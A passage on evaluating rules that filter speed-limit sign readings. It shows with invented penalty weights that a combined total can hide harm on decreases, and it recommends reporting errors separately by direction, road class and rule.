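A total that combines increases and decreases can hide a rule that helps with one and harms with the other. In the earlier example, the rules refused 3,000 false readings and 1,980 correct ones. Under the invented penalties from the earlier decision rule, accepting a false increase counts as 20 and refusing a correct one counts as 1. If all the refused readings were increases, the rules would avoid 3,000 × 20 = 60,000 in penalties and add 1,980. For decreases, the penalties are 5 and 10. If all the refused readings were decreases, the rules would avoid 15,000 and add 19,800, so they would do more harm than good.

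The test report should give four numbers for each direction: errors stopped, errors accepted, good signs refused and good signs accepted. Counting them separately for each road class and each rule shows where a threshold is wrong. The report should also give the size of each accepted error, since a hundred false 45s on a 35 mph street would otherwise count the same as a hundred false 85s.
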